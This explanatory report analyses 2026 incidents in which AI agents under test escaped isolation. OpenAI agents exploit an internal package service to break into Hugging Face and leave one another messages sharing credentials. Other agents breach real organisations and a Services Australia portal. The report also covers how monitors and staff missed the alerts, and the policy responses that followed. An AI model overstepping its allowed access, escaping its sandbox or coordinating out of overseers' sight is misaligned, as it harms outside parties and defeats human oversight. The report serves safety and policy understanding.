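Companies test dangerous abilities with some safeguards switched off, because they can't tell whether a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to try. Such tests rely heavily on isolation. When OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills in July 2026, the agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was itself online. They escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service, then used exposed credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search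 of solutions to their test.

The agents were supposed to work alone, but they also used the same service to leave messages for one another and share credentials and techniques. Once one agent had found a way past a safeguard, others could use it, so their attempts were no longer independent.

The agents also kept trying for a long time. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. An agent that cannot finish its task but does not give up may test a boundary many times, so a safeguard's low miss rate on a single attempt is less reassuring.

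On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. OpenAI's staff traced it to an evaluation, but the on-call team decided the run did not need to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that another team had noticed the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with an outage on 5 July did not realise how significant this was, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

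An alert prevents harm only if someone understands it and acts in time, so the success rates of these steps multiply. If a monitor detects 90% of problems, and staff correctly interpret 70% of the alerts and act in time on 80% of those, they stop only about half of the problems. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards its customers get would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, the usual software and standing instructions reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session OpenAI tried. OpenAI also says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

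These results suggest that the missing safeguards mattered, but they come from separate experiments, so multiplying them would not give a valid combined miss rate. OpenAI also ran the experiments after it knew what had happened. Auto-review doesn't check every action, either. In Codex, it reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox, and these agents started with a service they had permission to use.

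Outside researchers have examined only part of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June decision to let the run continue.

### Tests connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in isolation, but a set-up mistake had left them connected to the internet (Paganini, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, 2026). The three models involved responded differently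 to evidence that their targets were real, so a model's own judgment is an unreliable substitute for isolation.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had a similar incident days later without any mistake of this kind. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the scope of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to the technical paper that Willison quotes, the attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

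The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. Network monitoring therefore detected the activity, but up to three days after it began.

The 8% rate of misbehaviour is a poor guide to ordinary use, since few customers ask an agent to solve a hacking challenge without filters. But the filters and the isolation need to be very effective, because even if they made such behaviour a hundred times rarer, about 800 of every million runs like these would still include it.

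### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Medicare case from documents the Australian government released in November. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was doing an ordinary research task on medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved non-public data there. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the data consisted of totals, and the government believes the agent did not access personal information.

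The first body's defences held, but they did not protect the second. The product rule applies when an action has to pass every safeguard, but an agent that can choose among targets needs only one that is poorly protected. If each of 20 sites independently has a 5% chance of being open to attack, the chance that at least one is open is 64%.

OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. At that scale, internal work needs safeguards as much as customers' sessions do, but OpenAI says its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on employees' coding sessions. On 10 September, the company emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia read the message the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the agent had used it.

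OpenAI now monitors these runs as they happen. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that this had let the company report another case of unauthorised access, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. According to Infobae, Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that a search of hundreds of millions of conversation records had found no similar cases on Australian sites.

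Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate official review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations only ask officials to consider such a duty and set no start date. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), citing the Guardian, says that the government did not publish the review's findings. A reporting duty could shorten the 30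 days OpenAI took to warn Services Australia, but it could not shorten the almost two months that passed before OpenAI knew of the incident.
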